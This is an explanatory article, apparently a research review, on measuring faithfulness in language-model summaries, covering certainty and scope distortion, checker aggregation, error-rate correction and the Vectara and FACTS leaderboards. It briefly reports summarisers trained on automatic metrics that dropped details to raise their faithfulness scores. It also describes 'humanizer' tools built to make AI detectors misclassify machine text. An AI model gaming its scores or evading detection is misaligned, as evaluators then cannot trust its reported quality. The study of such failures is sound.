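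Models don't always raise certainty more often than they lower it. Llama lowered it more often on radiology sentences, and GPT-5.4 nano was about even on scientific findings. In the news task, the full GPT-5.4 model changed the certainty of 46.1% of findings but raised it in only 15.1%, so it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Larger models weren't consistently better, either. In the same task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed 55.7% of findings, compared with Haiku's 74.8%, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version.

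In radiology, when Claude Haiku repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of sentences more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. Evaluators of systems that summarise summaries should therefore compare the final version with the original source, not with the previous summary.

To go beyond single sentences, Belem and colleagues added a task of summarising whole documents and a step that matches each claim in the source with its counterpart in the output. Across the tasks, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims from academic abstracts, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These figures are closer to what a summary evaluator needs, but the researchers checked the matching method less thoroughly than they did the sentence-level judge.

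### What low human agreement means for the measure

To validate the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, the researchers had 129 people compare the certainty of texts drawn from 240 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was only about 0.25. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual annotator. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one annotator, but one annotator is a weak standard when people disagree this much.

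A single verdict of "slightly more certain" should carry little weight. Agreement would probably be higher on a clearer case, such as "may reduce" against "reduces". An evaluator who wants firm results could count only the "clearly" answers.

Low agreement also makes the published rates less reliable. A correlation shows whether the judge ranks pairs roughly as people do. It provides much less information about the judge's threshold for counting a slight difference rather than none, and the 30% to 49% range depends on that threshold. Comparisons between models or prompts are safer because the same judge applies the same threshold each time. The tilt toward increases is also more convincing than the overall rate, since random disagreement would produce about as many decreases as increases.

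### Counting only the hedged claims

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured the same problem by pairing each expression of uncertainty, the cue, with the medical finding it applies to, the target. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia". They sort cues into five levels:

- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probably present ("likely")
- possibly present ("may", "cannot exclude")
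- undetermined ("unclear")
- not asserted, only under investigation ("rule out")

The benchmark has 9,184 pairs from 1,200 hospital and pathology documents. Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote handover summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five pairs into definite statements. Telling them to preserve uncertain statements didn't fully prevent this. Rules extracted the pairs, and reviewers found 82% of a sample correct, so part of the apparent loss is probably due to labeling errors.

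These losses look far worse than those in Belem and colleagues' whole-document test, where certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of radiology sentences. The models and tasks differ, and the rates also have different denominators. Du and colleagues count only findings that come with a cue, while Belem and colleagues count every matched sentence, hedged or not. If ten of 100 sentences contain a hedge and five lose it, the rate is 5% over all sentences and 50% over the hedged ones. An evaluator needs the rate over hedged sentences to know whether a summariser keeps hedges.

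### Overgeneralised research summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied scope rather than certainty. They had ten models summarise 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles, and collected 4,900 summaries. They coded a text as "generalised" if its statements of results contained at least one of three features, and as "restricted" otherwise.

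| Feature | Restricted | Generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Most treated patients lost weight | Treated patients lose weight |
| Present tense | The drug reduced weight | The drug reduces weight |
| Guidance for action | The drug reduced weight | Doctors should offer the drug |

A summary counted as overgeneralised if it had a generalised conclusion and its source did not. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them. Kappa was between 0.79 and 0.95, far better than the agreement on certainty, presumably because tense and quantifiers are visible in the wording.

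The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had summaries that overgeneralised. The first prompt asked only for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
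| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |

Every model here except Claude drew generalised conclusions more often when asked for accuracy. Across the older and newer models together, the request multiplied the odds of such a conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The p-value of 0.020 was just below the study's corrected threshold of 0.025, so the average effect is not secure, although DeepSeek's increase from 29 to 67 is hard to dismiss. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this.

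For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had short summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly more general than the articles. Compared with the expert summaries, those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The study's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is true of odds but not of probabilities. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. If 40% of the expert summaries were generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries were, which is 1.9 times the expert rate. The comparison also left out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals.

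The coding counts each change once, whether it is serious or trivial. One source reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, dropping the doses, the comparison and the time limit. Another source stated that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of cancer, and DeepSeek wrote that the study concluded it "is associated" with one.

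The coding can also miss a lost hedge. S3 is already in the present tense ("the drug may also reduce"), and Peters and Chin-Yee counted hedged statements as generalised too, so S3 would probably count as generalised. C would then not register as an overgeneralisation, even though it drops all three qualifiers.

### Objections and newer evidence

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee's study detects changes of wording without showing that the broader claims are unreasonable. He argues that abstracts are unusually cautious and that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation, as a paper's discussion section does. He also tried the three prompts on their article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls this test anecdotal, and one article is weak evidence.

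The first objection is weaker when the question is faithfulness. The source doesn't support an inference that goes beyond it, even a reasonable one that might be acceptable in a discussion section. But Grawitch is right that a change of tense alone is weak evidence of a distorted claim.

Peters and colleagues tested whether such wording affects readers. They showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each written as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). On a five-point scale for how widely a finding applies, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the generics and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower, in an analysis that also included answers from two chatbots.

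ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the generics as more widely applicable than members of the public did. When asked how best to word a significant result, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic most often (52%), compared with only 6% of people. A summariser with that preference would tend to produce sentences like C.

The closest test of late-2026 models uses research reports drawn from many documents. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, use "smoothing" for conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole. One report claimed that a method for training models on data held by separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" differences between their data, but according to the cited evidence, performance still fell as those differences grew.

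For each claim, one language-model agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches for exceptions and limits. The method groups the evidence by topic, and a judge scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A claim that scores 3 or more counts as materially smoothed. On one benchmark, 27% of claims from GPT-5.6 Sol reached that threshold, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to use Claude for science summaries may therefore be out of date, although the two studies measure different things.

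The researchers then varied the input to two of the models. "Instructions" means they told the model to calibrate its claims, and "documents" means they gave it the full text of the sources it had cited. The table gives the percentage of claims that were materially smoothed.

| Model | Web search | Search and instructions | Documents | Documents and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 26 | 23 | 12 |
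| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 | 44 | 51 | 25 |

With web search, Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 2%, so they often had no access to the qualifications. Summarising one supplied text is closer to the setting in the "documents" column, where adding the instructions cut smoothing by about half. The percentages themselves are less certain, because a human annotator confirmed only 62% of the claims the judge scored 3 or more.

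A request to preserve a particular property thus looks more promising than a general request for accuracy. Belem and colleagues found support for this when they told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the certainty unchanged. Together, these instructions cut distortion of scientific findings from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news style. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases roughly equal, so the average signed change would have been near zero even though about 40% of the outputs were still distorted. An evaluator should therefore count increases and decreases separately.

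Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is a less dependable remedy. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues, however, found more certainty distortion at 0 than at their usual setting of 1, and most of the additional distortions were increases in certainty.

### When the number survives but the claim changes

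Checking numbers does not catch lost qualifiers, even when they apply to the numbers themselves. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, audited "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine-generated text so that AI detectors classify it as human-written. Their program extracts numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted passages of at least three words, then checks whether each survives in the rewrite.

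Each of the 11 commercial tools changed or lost at least one of these items in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes were to quoted passages, which were often sample phrases rather than anyone's actual words. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%.

The rules for numbers have a gap. A different value counts as a change, but dropping a word such as "nearly" does not. If a source had "nearly 500 patients" and the rewrite had "500 patients", the program would pass it. That change is minor, but the same rule would let more serious ones through:

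| Source | Rewrite | Number check | Is the rewrite supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 500 patients | 500 patients | Pass | Yes, as a round figure |
| At least 400 patients | 400 patients | Pass | No, if it means exactly 400 |
| Up to 31% had nausea | 31% had nausea | Pass | No |
| Two decades | Twenty years | Fail | Yes |

The last row is a false alarm that occurred in the audit, which treats any change of unit as an alteration. In two validation checks, the program caught 93% and 95% of the items that counted as altered under its own rules. Those rules don't cover lost hedges, so the figures don't measure how many of them the program missed. AI systems supplied all the labels for the validation.

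The words that limit what a number applies to can also be elsewhere in the sentence. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes instructions for writing test texts that lead a summariser to overgeneralise. In its example, adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter. If a summary reports only that adoption rose 12%, the figure is right but seems to apply to all clients everywhere.

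For quantities, a checker can fix this by storing the limiting word with the value, as in "at least 400" or "up to 31%". Code could then compare the limits as well as the numbers. A careful number check already needs fields for group and time, and comparing those would catch the missing region and quarter.

### A procedure for sentence C

C has no number, so the qualifiers themselves have to be the records.

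1. Find the source sentence that the claim depends on, here S3, and read its neighbours in case they contain a further condition.
2. List each phrase that limits the claim, with what it limits.
3. Look for each phrase in the summary sentence, accepting equivalents such as "might" for "may" or "younger than 65" for "under 65". Use the original sentence for this, since splitting it into claims can lose a qualifier.
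4. For each missing phrase, ask whether the source could be true and the summary false because of that loss.
5. Look for anything in the summary that strengthens the claim, such as "proves", "always" or a recommendation.
6. Have a judge compare the certainty of the two sentences in both orders, without marking which is the source. Ask about population, conditions and time in a separate question.
7. Correct the sentence and repeat steps 3 to 5 on the correction.

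For C, steps 2 to 4 give the following.

| Phrase in S3 | Kind | In C? | How S3 could be true and C false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Among patients under 65" | Population | No | The drug helps younger patients but not older ones |
| "may" | Certainty | No | The drug turns out to have no effect on admissions |
| "the difference was not statistically significant" | Certainty | No | The difference was due to chance |

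A word list can help with step 2 but can't complete it. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers, uses ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", to track changes in scientific writing. Their frequency in abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into wide use. Such a list suits trends across many texts, but in S3 it would find "may" and miss the other two phrases. Du and colleagues' list has 91 cues, but it covers uncertainty and negation, not age groups. A language model can propose the full list of qualifiers, and a program can then confirm that each phrase occurs word for word in the source.

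Step 7 is necessary because a correction can fix one fault and leave another, or create a new one.

| Possible correction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce hospital admissions. | Unsupported on the broad reading | The age limit is still missing |
| The drug reduces hospital admissions among patients under 65. | Unsupported | The finding is still too certain |
| Among patients under 65 the drug may reduce hospital admissions. | Supported | "May" leaves open that there is no effect, though a doctor would also want the caveat about significance |
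| The drug does not reduce hospital admissions. | Unsupported | A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that there is no effect |

A judge that compares only certainty could pass the first correction because it restores "may". The last one contains the opposite mistake to C, turning an uncertain result into a definite negative one, so a checker that looks only for exaggerated benefits could miss it.

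## From sentence scores to a verdict

Checking figures and qualifiers produces findings about single sentences. An editor deciding whether to publish a summary needs a verdict on the whole text, and a team choosing between summarisers needs an error rate for each. The verdict and the error rate depend on how the evaluator combines the findings as well as on how good the checker is.

The averaging rule gives a text the mean of its sentence scores. The strict rule passes a text only if every sentence reaches the cut-off. A third rule counts the errors and weights them by severity. An evaluator might give 1 point to a slip such as writing 32% instead of 31%, and 5 points to an error that could change a reader's decision, as B and C both could.

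The table shows these rules applied to the invented entailment scores for the drug trial summary (0.97, 0.62, 0.71, 0.98 and 0.96) and to two 20-sentence summaries. One has sentence B, again scoring 0.62, and nineteen faithful sentences scoring 0.97. The other has twenty faithful sentences scoring 0.97.

| Rule | Drug trial summary | 20 sentences including B | 20 faithful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
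| Mean | 0.848 | 0.9525 | 0.97 |
| Minimum | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Strict rule, cut-off 0.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Strict rule, cut-off 0.8 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Severity points, cut-off 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

In the longer text, the error about weight loss lowers the mean by less than 0.02. A cut-off of 0.96 on the mean would catch it, but would also fail a faithful summary whose sentences all scored 0.95. The minimum avoids this problem because extra correct sentences can't raise it, but it can't show that the drug trial summary has two serious errors instead of one.

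The severity count does show that, but only if the checker flags both sentences. At a cut-off of 0.5 it would flag neither, and the count would be zero. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and they can decide a comparison. A summary with six slips gets 6 points and one with a single serious error gets 5, but if a serious error counted for 10 points, the order would reverse. An evaluator should therefore fix the weights before seeing the results and publish the raw counts too.

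### The price of the strict rule

If a checker wrongly flags a share *f* of faithful sentences, and its false alarms are independent, the strict rule flags a faithful text of *n* sentences with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a checker wrongly flags 3% of faithful sentences and these false alarms are independent, the strict rule of rejecting a summary when any sentence is flagged will reject 14% of faithful five-sentence summaries and 46% of faithful 20-sentence ones. Keeping the rate to 5% for 20 sentences would require a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per sentence, and a cut-off that lenient would probably miss many more errors. False alarms are unlikely to be independent, since a source full of dialogue or tables may cause several in the same summary. If they cluster in a few summaries, the strict rule will reject fewer faithful summaries than this calculation predicts.

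The same effect can make a checker look better at catching bad texts than it is. Suppose it catches 40% of faulty sentences and wrongly flags 3% of faithful ones. If a 20-sentence summary contains one faulty sentence, the chance that the checker flags the summary is 1 − 0.60 × 0.97¹⁹, or 66%. Out of 100 such summaries, it would flag about 66, but in about 26 of those it would miss the real error and flag only faithful sentences. Recall measured on whole texts should therefore be reported with how often the checker flagged the right sentence.

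How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after the checker flags a sentence. Automatically rejecting 46% of good summaries would be unacceptable in most settings. If an editor reads the flagged sentences instead, the false alarms add little work, because they average 0.6 per 20-sentence summary.

### Averages and strict labels on long summaries

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, tested eleven checkers on summaries of long documents such as government reports, scientific papers and stories. They averaged each checker's sentence scores and passed any summary with a mean of at least 0.5. For judges that only label sentences, they used the share of sentences labelled consistent. The human labels followed the strict rule, so one inconsistent sentence made a summary inconsistent. The table shows results for five of the checkers on DiverSumm,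 a set of 293 summaries.

| Checker | AUC (%) | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 88.1 | 55.3 |
| INFUSE | 87.2 | 59.3 |
| AlignScore | 84.6 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 53.2 |
| FineSurE | 81.4 | 68.4 |

MiniCheck ranked the summaries best of these five, but the balanced accuracy of its verdicts was only slightly better than chance. The cut-off is probably the main reason, because it is applied to a score averaged over sentences, while the human label is strict. The government report summaries average 15 sentences, and GPT-4o would have to reject eight sentences to bring its score below 0.5, whereas the human label changes after one.

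Zhong and Litman conclude that the share of consistent sentences is a better standard than pass or fail for evaluating checkers on long summaries, unless most of the sentences are wrong. That is reasonable for comparing checkers, since pass or fail treats a summary with one bad sentence the same as one with ten. But the share doesn't tell an editor whether a particular summary contains a serious error. Zhong and Litman also recommend that future work focus on locating specific errors, because overall scores can obscure how well a checker detects them.

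FineSurE's results on UniSumEval, a larger collection with summaries by newer models, suggest how often the strict rule would flag faithful summaries. Annotators had marked 392 of 5,299 sentences as inconsistent. FineSurE flagged 1,129 sentences, and its published recall figures imply that about 285 of these were among the 392. It therefore caught 73% of the marked errors and flagged 17% of the remaining sentences. If these false alarms were independent, the strict rule would flag 61% of faithful five-sentence summaries. Some of the false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed.

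Averages also became less informative as summarisers improved. Gemini's scores correlated with human scores at 0.59 for summaries by older systems, but at only 0.14 for those by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. The other ten checkers' correlations on these newer summaries were close to zero. Part of the drop may be because mostly faithful summaries have similar averages, which leaves little variation to predict.

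### What a calibrated score means

An evaluator can adjust a checker's scores to match a target on average. Liu and colleagues do this with a cheaper model that predicts FineSurE's scores. They call its predictions calibrated if, for example, the summaries predicted to score 0.85 have a mean FineSurE score of 0.85. They group similar texts and fit a separate correction in each group that never reverses the order of the scores. If raw scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 correspond to targets of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, the method averages the last two targets and returns 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75.

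Calibration makes a score easier to interpret, but an average over sentences still doesn't establish whether a particular summary is faithful. Even if FineSurE made no mistakes, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 would mean only that, on average, 95% of the sentences in summaries with that score are faithful. Summaries of 20 sentences would then contain an average of one unfaithful sentence each.

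### From a flagged share to an error rate

The share of a system's summaries that a checker flags is not the share that contain errors. Suppose a checker has a recall of 0.40 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 on whole summaries, and 20 of every 100 summaries contain an error. It flags eight of the 20 flawed summaries and four of the 80 faithful ones, so the flagged share is 12%. Working backwards gives the correction:

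true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

= (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.20

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. It assumes the checker's recall and false alarm rate are the same on the new summaries as on the labelled ones used to measure them. All the rates must refer to the same unit, so recall measured on sentences cannot be used to correct the share of summaries flagged. Recall must be higher than the false alarm rate, or the flags carry no useful information.

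Small errors in these rates change the estimated true rate a lot. In the example, a false alarm rate of 0.02 would give a true rate of 26%, and one of 0.08 would give 12.5%. If the recall of 0.40 came from catching 20 of 50 flawed summaries, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.54. That uncertainty alone would put the true rate anywhere between 14% and 31%.

The checker's recall may also differ between systems, because it depends on the kind of error. Suppose 20% of system X's summaries contain a fabrication, and the checker catches 80% of these. Suppose 40% of system Y's summaries contain a wrong number or a lost hedge, and the checker catches 25% of these. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the checker flags 20% of X's summaries and 13% of Y's, so Y looks better although twice as many of its summaries contain errors. Correcting both rates with the same recall would leave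 the systems in the wrong order, so the evaluator has to label some summaries from each system to estimate its recall separately.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case where no correction is possible. They studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand and a language model that judges its conversations. The automatic quality gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged share is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, or no result if recall is also zero.

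The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge's scores had no effect on the gate. A summary checker could fail in the same way if its explanation listed a wrong number in the summary but the published verdict used only the average score. One can test for this by planting a serious error in a summary and checking whether the final verdict changes.

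### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, publishes a widely cited ranking of language models. The current version, introduced in late 2025, uses more than 7,700 private articles of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts such as technical manuals.

1. Each model summarises every article. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length.
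2. Vectara's checker, HHEM, gives each summary one score from 0 to 1.
3. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
4. The hallucination rate is the share of hallucinated summaries among those the model produced. Refusals do not count, but Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%.

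These figures are the shares of summaries that HHEM flagged, and the announcement doesn't give its recall or false alarm rate. In Yu and colleagues' test, Vectara's scorer raised no false alarms but caught only 27% of unfaithful texts. If the same rates held here, a published rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 37%. This is only an illustration, because the texts differ and the scorer version may too.

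Length can also affect the ranking. If 1% of a model's sentences were unfaithful, a perfect checker would flag 5% of its five-sentence summaries and 14% of its 15-sentence summaries. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, which a fair comparison of two models should take into account. The rate doesn't show whether an error was a wrong dose or a harmless addition, or whether the summary left out the main point.

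Refusals matter less, as long as they are rare. Suppose a model summarises 950 of 1,000 articles and HHEM flags 57 of the summaries, or 6.0%. If the model had also summarised the other 50 articles and HHEM had flagged half of those summaries, the rate would be 8.2%. Vectara's list of the top 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

Another checker would produce different rates. FaithJudge, a language-model judge whose prompt includes human annotations of other outputs, has a separate leaderboard. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates of 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.85% for GPT-4o. These aren't comparable with Vectara's main figures because both the tasks and the checker differ. The poster also plots the judge's recall and its accuracy on faithful outputs, the two figures needed for a correction.

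### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, applies the strict rule to each response. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* with 1,719 prompts, half of them private. Each prompt contains a document and a request for a summary, an answer to a question or a rewrite. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes version 2, which keeps these prompts but uses new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

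Each judge labels a response accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The score is the percentage of accurate responses, averaged over the two judges. Because a model could score well by saying almost nothing, the judges also decide whether each response properly answers the request. A response that doesn't properly answer it counts as inaccurate even if the document supports it. An example is a statement that wind energy is clean but has "some challenges".

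The researchers tested possible judges on 320 responses with human labels. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Unsupported responses caught, of 68 | Supported responses wrongly rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 (68%) | 69 (27%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 (49%) | 42 (17%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, version 1 prompt | 10 (15%) | 3 (1%) |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the judges in version 1, had the highest plain accuracy of the candidates, 80.9%, because it passed nearly every response. The researchers instead chose judges by macro-F1, which weights supported and unsupported responses equally. Because the judges changed, scores from versions 1 and 2 are not comparable, even though the prompts are the same.

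Because the two current judges make errors, scores span a narrower range than the true rates of supported responses. If their error rates held for every system, a model whose responses were all supported would score about 78%, and one whose responses all contained an unsupported claim would score about 42%, before any deduction for unhelpful answers. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The correction formula would convert that score to a true rate of about 95% supported responses, and a score of 70% to about 78%. These figures are rough because the test included only 68 unsupported responses, and the judges' error rates may well differ for newer models. But they suggest that a score of 76% does not mean that a quarter of the responses are unfaithful.

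The verdict also depends on the judges' prompt. For version 1, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates with GPT-4o, which missed between 18% and 98% of unsupported responses depending on the template. The template that missed the fewest also rejected 39% of supported responses.

The published score doesn't include the number, type or severity of errors. The prompts also exclude tasks that need mathematical reasoning or expert knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can summarise a clinical trial or calculate a difference correctly.

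### Combining imperfect checkers

Averaging the scores of two judges, as FACTS Grounding does, reduces the effect of either judge's preference for its own output, but it doesn't produce a better verdict on any single response. To reach that verdict, an evaluator has to choose whether a response counts as unfaithful when one judge flags it or only when both do. The table shows both choices for the two FACTS judges, assuming their mistakes are independent.

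| Rule | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Flag if either judge objects | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Flag only if both object | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The real gains would probably be smaller, because two language models are likely to miss some of the same subtle errors and reject some of the same unusual but faithful wording. Checkers that work differently should complement each other better. For example, a program that compares quantities could flag B, and a judge asked about certainty and scope could flag C. Since neither can detect the errors the other checks for, one flag should be enough to send the sentence to a reviewer.

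Agreement between checkers can also serve as a training signal. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained four models, from the 2019 summariser BART to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, without any human labels:

1. The model writes two similar summaries of the same source.
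2. SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore, which measures how similar the summary's sentences are to those in the source, each choose the better one.
3. The program discards the pair if they disagree, which happened for 27% to 37% of pairs.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the preferred summary.

The table gives AlignScore results, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

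| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 82.5 | 83.2 |

BART and GPT-J gained the most. Both had been trained on the BBC reference summaries, which often contain outside information, so part of their improvement may come from learning not to add such information. The newer models had less room to improve. Discarding disagreements raised the score in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and method of generating pairs, and lowered it slightly in the other five.

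All the evidence that the summaries became more faithful comes from automatic evaluation, with no human check of faithfulness. AlignScore was not part of the training signal, but it is an entailment-based checker like SummaC, so the two may miss the same errors. Ye and colleagues also had ChatGPT classify the errors, and in most cases it found fewer involving nouns, predicates and quantifiers.

ChatGPT also compared the overall quality of the summaries from before and after training, and rated the earlier ones higher in seven of eight comparisons. Its explanations suggested that the trained models left out details to reduce the risk of error. So a model can raise its faithfulness score without writing a more useful summary.

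The filter removes pairs on which the two checkers disagree, but it cannot correct a mistake they share. If both preferred "The drug reduces hospital admissions" to the version with "may", the pair would stay in the training data with the wrong label, and the summariser would learn to drop the hedge.

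## What human annotators catch and miss

Most scores for checkers measure how often the checker agrees with human labels. If the annotators overlooked a wrong number, flagging it counts as a false alarm and missing it counts as a correct answer. A ranking of checkers therefore depends on who read the summaries, what they had to mark, and how researchers turned those marks into labels.

### How the main benchmarks got their labels

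*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine existing sets of labelled news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. The table shows five of these sets. Its last column follows the conversion rules in *Averaging Bias*.

| Dataset | Annotators | What they labelled | When a summary counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | Three crowd workers | Each sentence | Every sentence is consistent |
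| SummEval | Five crowd workers and three researchers | The whole summary, from 1 to 5 | Every rating for consistency is 5 |
| FRANK | Three crowd workers | Each sentence, by error type | Most annotators found no error |
| CLIFF | Two experts | Each word | Nobody marked an error |
| Polytope | Three trained annotators | Spans of text | No span has a relevant error |

These rules give very different results for a subtle error. Suppose each reader has a 40% chance of noticing a swapped figure in a summary. With three independent readers, at least one will notice it 78% of the time, but two or more will notice it only 35% of the time, so the summary would usually count as faithful under FRANK's majority rule.

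The experts who annotated CLIFF agreed with each other about as much as the crowd workers who annotated QAGS. The crowd workers reached a kappa of 0.51 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 on BBC ones, while the two experts reached 0.45 and 0.35. Datasets also disagreed with each other. When Tang and colleagues removed duplicates while building AggreFact, they found 100 summaries that two datasets had labelled differently, and they decided these cases themselves. Of the 100, 98 appeared in both FRANK and the BBC set annotated by Maynez and colleagues.

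*MiniCheck* built LLM-AggreFact, a stricter benchmark, by converting ten datasets into examples that each contain a document, a claim and a yes-or-no label for whether the document supports the claim. It left out datasets with artificially inserted errors. Some of the original annotators could answer "partly supported", and LLM-AggreFact counts those claims as unsupported. Most claims contain two to four facts, so an "unsupported" label does not show which ones lack support.

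The benchmark later gained an eleventh dataset, *RAGTruth*, which has more detailed labels. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it by collecting 17,790 texts from six models, using 2,965 prompts. About a third of the texts are news summaries. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar fields and earned $25 an hour. Each saw the source and all six texts on one page, marked every unsupported span, and classified it as either a conflict with the source or an addition to it, and as either evident or subtle. True additions counted as errors but were tagged separately so that users could exclude them.

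Two people labelled each text independently, and a third reviewed it if their labels differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of texts and 78.8% of spans. This agreement is high, but it does not show that the labels are complete, because two people can overlook the same error.

### Whether people apply the strict rule

Most benchmarks assume that their annotators rejected any summary with an error. *Averaging Bias* tests whether people instead call a summary faithful when *most* of it is right. Its benchmarks have only one label per summary, so five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judged each sentence. The paper then compares the benchmark's label with the minimum of the sentence labels, which represents the strict rule, and with their mean, which represents the more lenient one.

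If the annotators were strict and the judge made no mistakes, the minimum would match the labels exactly and have a correlation of 1. The mean would do slightly worse. For summaries of *M* sentences, each faithful with probability *p*, its squared correlation would be

*M* *p*ᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + *p* + … + *p*ᴹ⁻¹)

With three sentences and *p* = 0.9, the correlation is 0.95. So if the mean matches the labels at least as well as the minimum does, that suggests the annotators were not strict, as long as the judge is accurate enough. Each cell gives the correlation for the minimum, then for the mean.

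| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
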